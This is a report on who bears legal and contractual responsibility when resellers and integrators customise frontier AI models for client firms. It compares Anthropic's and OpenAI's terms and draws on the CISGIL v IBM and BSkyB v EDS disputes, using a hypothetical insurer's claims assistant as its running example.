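# Who Answers for Misbehaviour When Resellers Customise Frontier Models for Client Firms

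## The firms between an AI lab and the people a system affects

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write, analyse documents and operate software. Only a few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train such models. Many businesses that want to use one hire another firm to supply access, adapt the model to their work and connect it to their systems. The finished system misbehaves if it harms someone or breaks a law, a contract or the lab's rules, whether or not anyone intended it. When that happens, each firm that helped build the system can blame the others.

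Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, draw such arrangements as a graph, with arrows running from each model or dataset to whatever someone builds from it. In one of their examples, an app that summarises doctors' visits, one organisation trains the language model, the app's developer trains it further, and two unrelated hospitals supply the data. They regard this division of labour as a sign of a healthy industry, since it cuts costs and lets firms specialise, but warn that it blurs responsibility and makes liability harder to assign.

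### What each firm supplies and controls

The lab trains the model and sells access to it, usually through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Buyers never hold the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour. The lab therefore controls what the original model learned, which kinds of customisation it offers, the usage policy that sets out what customers may do with the model, and how long each model stays on sale. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and perhaps two weeks for previews, but it reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 leaves the API on 11 December 2026, sixteen months later. A company whose system runs on it has to switch models, and the replacement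 may respond differently to the same instructions.

A cloud host runs a lab's model on its own platform and sells access alongside its other services. Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on general sale in its Foundry service on 17 November (Microsoft, 2026), and Amazon sells Anthropic's Claude models through its Bedrock service. In this report, a cloud host counts as a reseller, but it has the unusual power to choose which models its customers may train further and in which regions. Anthropic also states in *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* that on platforms a partner operates, the partner sets the models' retirement dates, which can differ from Anthropic's.

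Other resellers hold much less. Some only add model access to their own invoices, where the lab's terms allow resale, and others change the model's behaviour before reselling it. Evidence on how much business passes through them is incomplete. CRN's *Claude Maker Anthropic's Channel Strategy Takes Shape* quotes court filings of March 2026 in which Anthropic attributed "a sizable portion" of its public-sector sales revenue to "contractors, resellers, and systems integrators". Anthropic was arguing that a Pentagon decision would cost it those sales, so it had a reason to emphasise their share.

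The integrator builds the customised system. In February 2026, OpenAI signed up four consultancies to sell and install its platform for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software on their own). Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini* that BCG and McKinsey mainly advise leadership on where to use agents, while Accenture and Capgemini also handle data architecture, cloud infrastructure and connections to the systems a company runs on. An integrator that does this technical work chooses the instructions, training examples and connections, and usually knows better than anyone else why the system was built that way. The same firm may also be the reseller.

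The client firm commissions the system and uses it in its business. It supplies the data and the business rules, and it decides how much to rely on the output and whether an employee checks it. It is normally the only firm in the chain that outsiders, such as its customers, deal with. They have no contract with the integrator or the lab and no control over the system. A patient who receives a letter may not know that a model wrote it or whose model it was.

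### From written instructions to retraining

Customisation means any change to a model's behaviour after the lab releases it. The lightest form is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message and that users usually cannot see. It is ordinary text, so anyone with access can read it and change it in minutes.

The system can also search a company's files for passages relevant to a request and add them to the model's input, so an outdated policy manual can lead to an outdated answer. Connected tools let the model look up a customer record, send an email or change a database entry, which means it can take wrong actions as well as give wrong answers. Filters are separate checks that block or alter some requests and replies without changing the model itself. A badly set filter can block things it should let through.

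Fine-tuning is the heaviest form of customisation because it changes the model's weights. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a procedure in which the customer collects example requests paired with the desired answers, uploads them, runs a training job and tests the result on examples held back from training. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and sees improvements with 50 to 100. Microsoft, which offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models in Foundry, says in *Customize a model with fine-tuning* that ten examples make no noticeable difference and that good practice is to use hundreds or thousands. Microsoft's method, low-rank adaptation, trains only a small subset of the model's parameters.

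Fine-tuning also makes lighter forms of customisation, such as the system prompt, harder to change safely. Microsoft tells customers to run a tuned chat model with the same system prompt they used in training, since a different one may make it perform worse. An employee who edits a line of the prompt months later, unaware that it appeared in every training example, could disrupt behaviour that the training produced. Fine-tuning is also harder to inspect than a prompt, because nobody can tell what the examples taught the model by reading its weights.

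OpenAI itself checks each tuned model in 13 safety categories, including hate, self-harm, violence and illicit advice, and blocks the model if too many answers in a category fail. No category covers wrongly refusing a valid insurance claim. OpenAI leaves testing for errors of that sort to the customer, and advises customers to run separate evaluations suited to their use.

The ranking of customisations from light to heavy is based on how deeply they change the model, and it predicts harm poorly. A one-line instruction to close incomplete files could do more damage than careful fine-tuning if the assistant can write to a live database.

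Fine-tuning is also becoming harder to buy. OpenAI closed its self-serve platform on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not recently run a tuned model. Remaining customers will not be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027, though their existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying models. Cloud hosts still offer some fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Showing tag results for reinforcement fine-tuning* lists a restricted general release in May 2026 for GPT-5, using a method that rewards answers according to a grader's score. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. Firms that want the newest models therefore mostly customise them with prompts, documents, tools and filters.

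### What it means to answer for misbehaviour

People may mean any of four burdens when they ask who is responsible for a misbehaving system, and establishing who bears one does little to establish who bears the others.

Compensating an outsider means paying the person the system harmed, after a judgment or a settlement. The payer may be a firm the outsider has never dealt with, because some legal claims do not depend on a contract.

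A client firm that has compensated its customer may try to recover the money from the integrator under an indemnity, a promise to pay another party's costs if a third party makes a specified kind of claim. A liability cap, often a year's fees, may limit how much the firm recovers. The customer has no part in this and may never hear of it.

A firm can owe duties to a regulator even when nobody has sued or been harmed. The EU AI Act, for example, places duties on providers (roughly, whoever develops or brands a system) and deployers (whoever uses it professionally). Two firms can agree on who pays for compliance, but their agreement does not release either from its own duty.

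A firm also needs the technical means to fix a fault, which no contract can give it. Hopkins and colleagues formalise this with a graph in which each component results from an operation that its maker applies to the components upstream. The maker can change only that operation. Control is "dispersed" when firms upstream can alter their parts so that no change to the maker's own operation restores the old behaviour. Suppose a lab replaces a model and the new one reads ambiguous medical notes more strictly. The integrator can rewrite the prompt, which may be enough. If it isn't, the only remedy may be to switch suppliers.

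The same analysis suggests that faults are hard to find in these systems. The parts of a modular product stay distinct after assembly, so an inspector can trace a failure to one of them. Hopkins and colleagues compare AI components to a blended soup, because quite different combinations of original model and later training could produce the same final behaviour. A firm also tends to know its direct suppliers but little about those firms' own suppliers. In Hopkins and colleagues' experiments, explanations of a system's decisions became less faithful as the chain grew longer and wider, which matters to a client firm that has to explain a decision to a customer.

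The four burdens can fall on different firms in a single case. The client firm might compensate the customer and face the regulator, the integrator might reimburse a capped share, and the lab might owe nothing to anyone in the dispute, despite being the only one able to change the underlying model. The firm best placed to prevent a repetition would then have the weakest financial reason to do it.

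### Partner programmes and the labs' own service firms

In 2026 both labs enlarged the layer of firms between themselves and their business customers. By March Anthropic had committed $100 million to its Claude Partner Network, which gives consultancies and integrators training, certification and help with sales. CRN reported that Accenture had pledged to give 30,000 of its people access to Claude, and Cognizant up to 350,000. OpenAI (2026) announced its Partner Network on 14 June, with $150 million and a target of 300,000 certified consultants by the end of the year. These numbers are a better guide to the firms' ambitions than to their current activity, because OpenAI's figure is a target and Cognizant's counts employees with permission to use Claude, many of whom will never build anything for a client.

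OpenAI sorts its partners into three tiers by sales performance, technical capability, joint selling and deployment experience. The announced criteria do not include how the partners' systems behave once clients use them.

The labs have also moved into integration themselves. On 11 May OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it majority-owns and controls, with more than $4 billion of initial investment. Its 19 partners include McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini. The company's engineers work inside client firms and connect OpenAI's models to the clients' data, tools and controls. The purchase of Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm, was to bring about 150 of these engineers. In July, Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* reported a second acquisition, which brought the total into the hundreds. OpenAI describes the company as both a standalone business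 unit and an extension of OpenAI, and promises customers "a unified experience" whether they work with OpenAI or the Deployment Company.

In *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026), Anthropic announced on 4 May a venture with those two investment firms and Goldman Sachs to serve mid-sized companies such as community banks and regional health systems. The venture was named Ode with Anthropic in July. Hellman & Friedman (2026) call it a standalone company, yet its operational core consists of Anthropic engineers and the staff of Fractional AI, a services firm acquired in May. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*, put the venture at $1.5 billion and noted that it uses rival labs' models where Claude does not fit, so Anthropic's engineers could work on a system that runs on a competitor's model. Stanciuc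 (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* that Anthropic also plans a European consultancy with the private equity firm Hg, with hubs in London and Berlin.

A lab's own employee may now write the system prompt for a client firm whose contract names a separate company. This makes it less safe to assume that the lab only makes the general model and somebody else customises it. Whether the lab is then responsible as a lab, as an integrator or not at all depends on which company signed the contract and whose staff did the work.

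Ownership also links companies in the other roles. Anthropic and its partners expect the venture's first customers to include companies that the investors already own (Anthropic, 2026). The Spanish bank BBVA is a founding partner of the Deployment Company and also a customer of OpenAI's engineers, one of whom helped it raise the accuracy of a credit-risk tool from under 60% to 80%, according to Zhao Ying (2026), in *全力推动企业部署AI*. A client firm that shares an owner with its integrator, or owns part of it, may be slow to start a dispute. Anthropic's *Partnerships* reports that Accenture, which installs Claude for clients, also agreed in September to evaluate Anthropic's frontier AI from inside the lab, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years.

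### The insurer's claims assistant

In a hypothetical case, a health insurer hires an integrator to build an assistant that helps handle claims. The integrator fine-tunes a lab's model on the insurer's old claim letters, writes the system prompt and connects the result to the claims database. Once in use, the assistant refuses valid claims, telling policyholders that their treatment is not covered when it is. Nobody at the insurer, the integrator or the lab intended this.

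The insurer is the client firm, and the policyholders are outsiders who have a contract with the insurer but not with the integrator or the lab. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning platform to new customers, so an integrator starting such a project with an OpenAI model late in 2026 would need to be an established fine-tuning customer or go through a cloud host.

The rest of the story is close to current practice. In a job advertisement titled *Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE), Healthcare*, OpenAI seeks engineers to build systems for "payers", the American term for health insurers and others that pay for care, and to connect those systems to claims systems. The engineers would also define the evaluations and launch criteria. If the insurer in the story had hired OpenAI, the lab and the integrator would have been the same company.

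In the invented case they are separate, and the refusals could have several causes. The old letters may contain too many refusals, or refusals under rules that the insurer has since dropped. The prompt may tell the assistant to ask for documents that the policy does not require. The assistant may misread a field in the database, or the lab's original model may handle medical language badly. A policyholder cannot tell from the refusal letter which of these caused the refusal.

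## What the labs' terms make resellers and integrators answer for

When the insurer's assistant refuses valid claims, the firms involved can tell who answers to the lab before anyone has found the fault. Anthropic and OpenAI each place the duties in their terms on the "Customer", the company that accepted the terms and holds the account. That could be the integrator or the insurer. If an engineer opens an account to build a prototype and the finished system keeps using it, the engineer may have decided which company is the Customer without noticing.

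### Whose account it is

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow a customer to build Claude into products that it offers to its own customers, so an integrator can hold the account and serve the insurer through it. The integrator then answers to Anthropic for everything that happens under the account, including requests from the insurer's staff. Anthropic promises to defend the integrator and its personnel against certain lawsuits, but that promise does not cover the insurer.

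OpenAI's equivalent is its Services Agreement. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms, dates the current version to 1 January 2026. The May 2025 version makes the customer responsible for anyone who uses the customer's application and gives third parties no rights. An insurer that used the model through its integrator's account would therefore have no claim under that agreement if the service failed.

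An integrator may also serve several clients from one account. Anthropic can suspend a customer's access if any user breaks its rules, so one client's conduct could interrupt service for the others.

The positions reverse if the insurer opens its own account and lets the integrator work inside it. OpenAI counts a customer's consultants among that customer's "End Users", so the insurer answers to OpenAI for what the integrator's engineers do. The assistant would most likely also count as the insurer's own application, even if the integrator wrote the whole prompt. The integrator owes OpenAI nothing under that agreement, and the insurer has to rely on its separate contract with the integrator if something goes wrong.

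Some projects start on the integrator's account and move to the client's. OpenAI forbids customers to sell or transfer API keys, the credentials that let software use an account, so the integrator cannot hand over its key when the work ends. The insurer needs its own account, and from then on it is the Customer under OpenAI's terms.

A client that buys through a reseller may still be the Customer under the lab's terms. Carahsoft sells technology to US public bodies, and it offers OpenAI's services on terms that carry a federal approval mark of 30 April 2026. An agency signs its order form with the reseller and may pay the reseller's invoices, but its agreement is with OpenAI, and an addendum names the government as both Customer and End User. The agreement mentions the reseller only in connection with orders, invoices and payment, and gives it no duty concerning how the model behaves.

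These government terms depart from OpenAI's standard ones in ways that favour the buyer. OpenAI replaced the customer's duty to indemnify it with a warranty from the agency that its applications will not lead to third-party claims against OpenAI. The warranty is nearly as broad as the indemnity, but the liability cap covers damages for breach of warranty and does not cover an indemnity. Both parties must sign any material change to the terms. OpenAI also removed policy violations from the main list of grounds for suspension, and it must follow the government's procedure for contract disputes to suspend for that reason. OpenAI attributes the changes in the addendum to procurement law, so a private insurer should not expect similar terms without negotiating for them.

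OpenAI asks for more when agencies use its API in the environment it reserves for federally accredited services. The agencies must limit a chat application to set topics or base its answers on trusted documents. They must also run moderation tools and tell OpenAI about notable spikes in severe abuse.

### The two labs' terms side by side

The labs' standard terms are very similar on most points. The differences that matter to an integrator are in the warranties and in how freely the lab can end the service.

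| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Resale | Only with Anthropic's express approval | No resale or leasing of accounts, and no trade in API keys |
| Activity under the account | Customer answers for all of it | Customer answers for all of it, including use through its applications |
| Judging outputs | Customer decides whether they suit the purpose and where a person should review them, and must warn users to check facts | Customer alone answers for using them and for checking their accuracy and suitability |
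| Warranty on the service | None on quality or accuracy | Service will match its documentation in all material respects |
| Liability cap | Fees for the previous 12 months | Amount paid to OpenAI in the previous 12 months |
| Suspension | Suspected breach by the customer or any user, security risk, legal bar, sharp rise in costs, or loss of a necessary supplier | Breach by the customer, legal requirement, or a "Security Emergency" |
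| Early termination by the lab | At any time, on 30 days' notice | For uncured breach, insolvency, or an infringement problem that OpenAI cannot practicably fix |

Both labs let customers build the model into their own products, but neither defines how much a firm must add for this not to count as resale. An integrator whose system reads policies and claims files has a strong case that it has added enough. One that forwards a client's questions to Claude with a two-line prompt is much closer to resale, and would be wise to get Anthropic's approval in writing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also bans some cheaper routes, such as sending clients' requests through consumer subscriptions.

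The labs also restrict what an integrator may do with the outputs. Anthropic requires permission before anyone trains an AI model on them. OpenAI lets customers use outputs to fine-tune models through its own service and to train classifiers they keep to themselves, but not to develop competing models. An integrator would need Anthropic's consent to save money by training a smaller model on Claude's claim letters.

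Neither lab promises that its models' answers will be right. OpenAI's warranty could help an integrator if a documented feature stopped working as described, but it would be of little use if the model misread an insurance policy, because OpenAI expressly declines to guarantee accurate outputs.

Customers get even less protection on features that a lab has not fully released. OpenAI accepts no liability for anything it labels beta or preview. An undated archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limited the company's liability for such features to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever was lower, and offered no indemnity. An integrator that builds a client's system around a preview feature may therefore recover little or nothing from the lab if the feature fails.

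The labs have broad power to suspend service. OpenAI's definition of a Security Emergency includes use that could reasonably result in liability to a third party, which might cover a series of wrongful refusals, but OpenAI commits to keeping the suspension narrow where it can. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes. An integrator that has promised the insurer uninterrupted service could therefore break its own contract even if the lab has not breached its terms. The same could happen if Anthropic ended the agreement on 30 days' notice in the middle of a two-year project.

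### What the indemnities cover

Both labs promise to defend a customer against third-party claims that it has infringed intellectual property, such as copyright. Anthropic covers its training data and the outputs of authorised, paid use. OpenAI covers the services themselves in its main agreement, and its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, extend the promise to outputs for API customers. Neither lab's promise applies to outputs that are false or harmful, so if a policyholder sues the integrator over a wrongful refusal, the integrator cannot ask either lab to defend it.

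The exclusions also remove some of the protection against infringement claims, and they cover work that integrators ordinarily do. Anthropic does not pay to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's modifications or data, or from combining Claude with other companies' technology. OpenAI's main agreement has similar exclusions.

OpenAI's promise about outputs is narrower. It doesn't apply if the customer combined the output with another company's products or ignored a relevant safety feature. Read literally, the first exception would exclude almost any assistant connected to a claims database. An arbitrator might insist on some link between the combination and the infringement, but the wording doesn't require one.

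It is also unclear how OpenAI's terms treat fine-tuning. Its *Business Terms*, since replaced, expressly excluded claims arising from fine-tuning or customisation by anyone other than OpenAI. The Services Agreement, which took effect on 31 May 2025 according to the forum post *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), refers only to modification. The customer chooses the examples but OpenAI runs the training, so either could be said to have modified the model. An integrator would be unwise to rely on this ambiguity, because OpenAI also excludes claims arising from the customer's content or application.

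The customer's promises to the lab go well beyond intellectual property. The May 2025 agreement requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the customer's applications, to its content (both inputs and outputs), or to use that breaks the agreement. If a policyholder sued OpenAI over a wrongful refusal, the claim would relate to a customer's application, so the account holder would have to cover OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, even if the account holder had followed every rule.

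OpenAI's indemnity clause has no exception for harm caused by a defect in OpenAI's own model, though a court or arbitrator might refuse to enforce it that far. The clause is probably still in the 2026 version, because the addendum to the OpenAI government terms of April 2026 still strikes out any duty of the customer to indemnify OpenAI.

Anthropic's written terms require less. Customers indemnify Anthropic against claims related to their inputs or data, or to any use that breaks the usage policy, the service-specific terms or the restrictions on resale and competition. They owe nothing to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's violation of law or breach of the agreement.

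The labs' terms may differ little in practice. A claim file becomes an input when the integrator's system sends it to the model, and Anthropic could argue that a lawsuit over the refusal of that claim is "related to" the input. The exception for Anthropic's own violations is the more useful difference for the customer, who would have to prove a violation to rely on it.

### Why the cap protects the lab more than its customer

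Both labs cap each side's liability at twelve months' fees, but the cap doesn't cover indemnities. ConductAtlas quotes the same exception in the OpenAI terms that it tracks. Only the account holder owes an indemnity over a wrongful refusal. If a policyholder sues the lab and that indemnity applies, the account holder's liability has no contractual limit. If the account holder sues the lab for poor service, it can normally recover a year's fees at most, and both labs also exclude most claims for lost profits and other indirect losses.

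OpenAI's liability cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms list no such exception, although the contract's governing law may impose one.

Buying through a reseller makes the liability cap harder to calculate. OpenAI bases the cap on what the customer "paid to OpenAI". Its government terms keep that wording, even though they let an agency pay Carahsoft instead. Someone could argue that such an agency paid OpenAI nothing, so the cap is zero. A tribunal would probably count the money the reseller passed on, perhaps without the reseller's margin. Anthropic avoids part of this problem by referring to fees paid for the services, without naming the recipient.

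These doubts may last because both labs send most disputes with ordinary customers to arbitration, where decisions are usually private and do not bind later tribunals. A firm that wants certainty about the cap or the exclusions has to negotiate clear terms before signing.

### Buying the model from a cloud host

Anthropic's archived terms, which name Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, require a customer that uses Claude through a cloud host to comply with the host's policies and agreements as well as Anthropic's. Anthropic accepts no responsibility for the platform and warns that changes to it may materially affect the customer's use of the model. If a change by Amazon disrupted the insurer's assistant, the account holder would have to complain to Amazon under Amazon's terms. If the model itself gave bad answers, using a host would not add to what Anthropic promises.

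Anthropic also has no access by default to customers' inputs and outputs on these hosting platforms, so it is less likely to notice a breach. For what it calls "Covered Models", however, it may keep inputs and outputs and review them for safety, even if it had earlier agreed not to retain a customer's data.

Anthropic applies the same usage policy whether a firm buys Claude directly, through a cloud host or from an authorised reseller. The policy also covers end users of products built on Claude.

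### Anthropic's conditions for refusing a claim

A customer that breaches the usage policy can lose access to the model, and the breach is also one of the events that trigger the uncapped indemnity. For an insurer, the important part of the policy is its requirements for "High-risk AI Recommendations", which cover eleven areas, including credit, housing and employment. The insurance area includes deciding claims and determining whether a treatment is covered or medically necessary.

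Anthropic attaches two conditions to such recommendations. A qualified person must meaningfully review each one, with the power to change it, before anyone acts on it or passes it to the individual as advice. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence if the law requires one for the work, and remains responsible for the decision. The individual must also be told that AI helped produce the recommendation, although the firm need not identify the model.

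Anthropic waives its human review requirement for some decisions that wholly favour the individual, where the law permits. An assistant may pay a claim in full without human review, but a person must review any decision to reduce the payment or attach conditions.

If the assistant in the insurer's case sends refusals straight to policyholders, it breaches the usage policy whenever a refusal involves a judgement about coverage, even if the refusal is correct. The insurer could comply by letting the assistant approve claims automatically and sending every proposed refusal or partial payment to a trained claims handler. The letter to the policyholder would also have to disclose the use of AI.

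Some of the assistant's behaviour is harder to classify. Anthropic exempts fixed rules that leave the model no judgement about the individual, so automatically refusing a claim because the policy had lapsed may need no review. Concluding from medical notes that a treatment was unnecessary plainly does need review. Repeatedly requesting documents that the policy does not require falls between the two, because it does not formally decide the claim but can prevent payment as effectively as a refusal.

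Anthropic also leaves "meaningfully" undefined. A handler who confirms each refusal in a few seconds, without opening the file, would probably not meet that standard. The policy sets no minimum review time and does not require the firm to keep records of its reviews, so a firm could neglect them for months without leaving evidence that Anthropic could request.

These conditions affect integrators more than they did a year ago. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), published on 15 August, explained that the high-risk requirements applied to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses. An integrator whose system gave recommendations only to an insurer's staff could have argued that it needed no safeguards, although a letter to a policyholder would have been consumer-facing even then.

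The current policy lists no exemption for business customers. Anthropic now applies the requirements to anyone who uses its products to make a high-risk recommendation, whoever sees the output first. It still exempts internal drafting and summaries that don't make the final recommendation.

Such a change can disrupt a project already under way. Anthropic may update its terms on 30 days' notice, or immediately if the law changes. An integrator that priced a two-year contract in 2025 without budgeting for human reviewers may now have to pay for them. OpenAI protects customers with individually signed order forms from most later changes, but not integrators that accepted the standard terms online.

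The reviewer may also work for the insurer rather than the integrator. If the integrator holds the account, it answers to Anthropic for the review, but the insurer decides how many claims handlers to employ and how long they spend on each file.

### Agents that act for the customer

If the assistant closed claims directly in the database, the refusals could do harm even if no letter was sent. Anthropic makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they "build or deploy" follow the usage policy, including when those agents act through tools, browsers or connected systems.

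OpenAI's most specific clause is in the section of its service terms on Dots, its personal agents, and related agentic features. Under this clause, the customer decides what access and authority an agent gets and is responsible for what the agent does with them. The customer must provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences, including clear instructions, limits and a review of the agent's actions. It is unclear whether "related agentic features" include an agent that an integrator builds through the API, but the account holder would answer for such an agent anyway, because it has a general responsibility for activity on the account.

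OpenAI takes a different approach to GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that one user can build and share with others. As far as OpenAI is concerned, the builder is solely responsible for a GPT's instructions and connections and for output based on them, even when someone else is using it.

Anthropic's phrase "build or deploy" covers both firms in the insurer's case, since the integrator built the assistant and the insurer deployed it. Anthropic has little reason to divide responsibility between them, because it can turn to whichever firm holds the account. If the assistant wrongly closes a thousand claims, the integrator and the insurer have to check their own contract to see which of them pays.

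## Dividing duties between the integrator and the client firm

Integrators and their clients usually keep their contracts confidential, so the wording mostly becomes public when a project fails and the dispute reaches court. One of the fullest examples is IBM's contract with CIS General Insurance (CISGIL), which sold home and motor policies in the UK. In June 2015 CISGIL hired IBM to build a new IT system for £50.2 million and run it for ten years for an estimated £125.6 million. IBM hired a software company, Innovation Group, to supply and adapt the core product. The project fell far behind, IBM terminated the contract in July 2017, and CISGIL sued. The trial judgment, *Full judgement of CISGIL v. IBM dispute on Digital transformation* (O'Farrell, 2021), sets out many of the clauses and what each firm did under them.

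An AI integrator would recognise most of those clauses. They rest on the assumptions that software gives the same result for the same input, and that it changes only when one of the parties changes it. But a lab's model may give different results for the same claim, and the lab can retire the model without asking either firm.

### Writing down what the system should do

A specification lists what the client wants, so both firms can later check whether the supplier delivered it. CISGIL's experts used demonstrations and workshops with IBM and Innovation Group to compare the standard product with 551 requirements. An earlier spreadsheet had listed 104 of the 414 in-scope items as needing some customisation or new development. Where the product fell short, CISGIL had to choose between changing its procedures and asking for custom software.

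Many requirements of this kind have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the system can print a renewal letter. But no model will meet a requirement like "refuse only invalid claims" every time. The insurer in the claims-assistant case therefore has to say how many wrongful refusals it will accept per thousand valid claims, and set a looser limit for harmless mistakes such as a clumsy sentence. If an action must be banned absolutely, the integrator should withhold the permission, for example by giving the assistant a database account that cannot close claims, because an instruction in the prompt may fail.

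The insurer must also settle what counts as a valid claim. Experienced handlers may disagree about whether a treatment was medically necessary, and an integrator facing a complaint will point that out. If handlers decide a set of past claims before work starts and record their reasons, both firms can measure the assistant against those decisions.

Old data needs a separate clause. CISGIL had to extract the data from its existing systems and IBM had to convert and load it, but the contract relieved IBM of any duty to clean it. That division is reasonable for ordinary records, where a wrong address affects one customer. But if an integrator fine-tunes a model on old claim letters, refusals under a rule the insurer has since dropped can affect how the model handles every similar new claim. The same wording in an AI contract would let the integrator train on the letters without reading any of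 them. The insurer knows which rules it has dropped, and the integrator can count how many letters apply them, so each should have to report what it knows before training starts.

### Testing at handover and afterwards

Normally the supplier tests the software first, and then the client's staff try it themselves in user acceptance testing. In February 2017 IBM complained to Innovation Group that this second stage had revealed nearly 1,000 of Innovation Group's defects, which it should have found earlier. In court, however, IBM argued that CISGIL had tested too slowly and incompetently. O'Farrell held IBM responsible for the critical delays, which she traced to Innovation Group's inadequate resources and poor work.

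A model can pass a test by luck. An assistant that wrongly refuses 1% of valid claims will pass a test of 100 valid claims without an error more than a third of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the insurer needs to test about 300 valid claims and see no wrongful refusals. The contract should therefore state how many claims the test will include, where they come from and how many errors the assistant may make. It should also record the exact model version, prompt, documents and tool permissions tested, because the result applies only to that combination.

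The firms should also agree which payments depend on passing. Under a contract worth more than £175 million, IBM sent CISGIL an invoice for £2.9 million. IBM said the invoice covered software licences and was due regardless of other milestones. CISGIL refused to pay, saying that IBM had not reached the relevant milestone. IBM then terminated the contract under a clause that applied only to "undisputed" invoices, and the court held that it had no right to do so.

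After the client accepts the system, service levels apply. They usually set targets such as availability and response time, and the supplier gives the client a credit if it misses one. An assistant could meet both targets while refusing every claim it received, so an AI contract also needs a target for errors, measured on a sample of live decisions that a person has rechecked.

A fair penalty is hard to set because the number of errors found each month varies by chance. Suppose the contract allows the assistant to refuse 2% of valid claims, and the insurer rechecks 200 valid claims a month. An integrator that performed exactly as promised would average four wrongful refusals a month in that sample. If five triggered a credit, it would pay in more than a third of months. A trigger of eight would penalise it in about one month in twenty, but would also miss a doubling of the error rate in nearly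 half of months. Pooling several months' samples distinguishes poor performance from chance more reliably, but delays the warning.

Somebody also has to recheck the assistant's work. An integrator has little reason to look for errors that would cost it money, and the insurer may be using the assistant because it wants fewer people reading claims. If the contract sets an error target without naming the reviewers and paying for their time, it is quite possible that nobody will measure the error rate.

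### What an integrator can promise about a model it did not make

IBM warranted that the system would meet CISGIL's requirements throughout the contract and that IBM had taken all reasonable steps to satisfy itself about the risks of the work. CISGIL claimed £70.4 million under the second warranty, arguing that Innovation Group had developed the product for the United States and that it was not the proven, off-the-shelf package IBM had offered. CISGIL eventually won damages for the delays and the wrongful termination instead.

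A warranty that a system will meet its requirements for ten years is dangerous for an AI integrator, since no lab promises to keep a model on sale that long. The integrator can more safely promise that a named version achieved a stated result on agreed claims, and promise to keep the error rate within a limit while that version is in use. IBM's promise about its own investigations suits AI better, because an integrator can truthfully say that it read the lab's documentation, tested the model on the client's kind of work and checked the usage policy.

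Claims the integrator's sales staff make before the contract is signed can matter more than any of these warranties. In 2000 the broadcaster BSkyB (Sky) chose Electronic Data Systems (EDS) by tender to build a customer-management system. Fenwick Elliott's *BSkyB Ltd & Another v HP Enterprise Services UK Ltd & Others* (2010) gives the price as £48 million and the original launch target as April 2001. The system went live in March 2006.

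The contract capped EDS's liability at £30 million and excluded lost profits, business and anticipated savings, according to The In-House Lawyer. In January 2010 the trial judge held that EDS had fraudulently misrepresented how long the work would take, and so induced Sky to sign the letter of intent and the main contract. Both sides accepted that the cap could not limit EDS's liability for deceit. In a later judgment on costs, Ramsey (2010) recorded that EDS accepted damages of at least £270 million. DWW's *Case comment BSkyB Ltd & Anor v HP Enterprise Services UK Ltd* (2010) reports that the parties settled in June 2010 for £318 million, including costs.

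Ramsey attributed the fraud to one senior EDS employee, Joe Galloway, who also lied in the witness box, and found no systematic fraud by the company. Sky failed to prove deceit about EDS's resources, costs, methods or use of proven technology. It did prove that some of EDS's statements were negligent, but Mondaq's *The BSkyB and EDS Litigation* notes that those claims remained subject to the cap. EDS would therefore have owed at least £240 million less if Galloway had been careless rather than dishonest.

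Deceit in English law includes recklessness, which means not caring whether a statement is true. A salesperson who tells the insurer that an assistant is "98% accurate on claims", knowing that nobody has tested it on claims, comes close to recklessness. One who relies too readily on another client's results has probably only been negligent. An integrator can protect itself by keeping the test report behind every figure in its pitch, and the client can ask to see the report and attach it to the contract.

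According to Mondaq, once Sky had proved deceit, EDS also could not defend that claim by arguing that Sky had caused the failure itself by changing its requirements or neglecting its own duties. Integrators often use this argument. One that blames the client's data for wrongful refusals could face the same difficulty if it won the work with an accuracy figure it knew to be invented.

However, Sky won its judgment ten years after the contract, following a 110-day trial. It put its legal costs at £49 million, and Ramsey awarded it only 85% of them because it had lost on many of its allegations. Few buyers of an AI assistant could afford such a long case to prove fraud, so a well-drafted warranty is likely to be worth more to them than a fraud claim.

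### When the lab, or an office clerk, changes the system

IBM's contract allowed changes only through a set procedure, and both parties had to sign any variation of the agreement. For ordinary software, change control keeps the specification up to date and settles the price of extra work before anyone starts it.

The arrangement worked less well when the change came from further up the supply chain. Innovation Group built the motor-insurance release on a newer version of its product than it had used for the home-insurance release. Carrying fixes across from the older version took substantial extra work, which O'Farrell counted among the causes of critical delay. IBM had to answer to CISGIL for that delay.

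A lab's decision to retire a model creates the same kind of work, but neither the integrator nor the client can refuse the change. The contract should therefore say who reads the lab's notices, who retests the system, who pays, and what happens if the replacement model fails the acceptance test. OpenAI's six months' notice for a generally available model should be enough time for an orderly retest. The two weeks it may give for a preview model probably aren't, so a client could reasonably require the integrator to get its consent before relying on a preview model.

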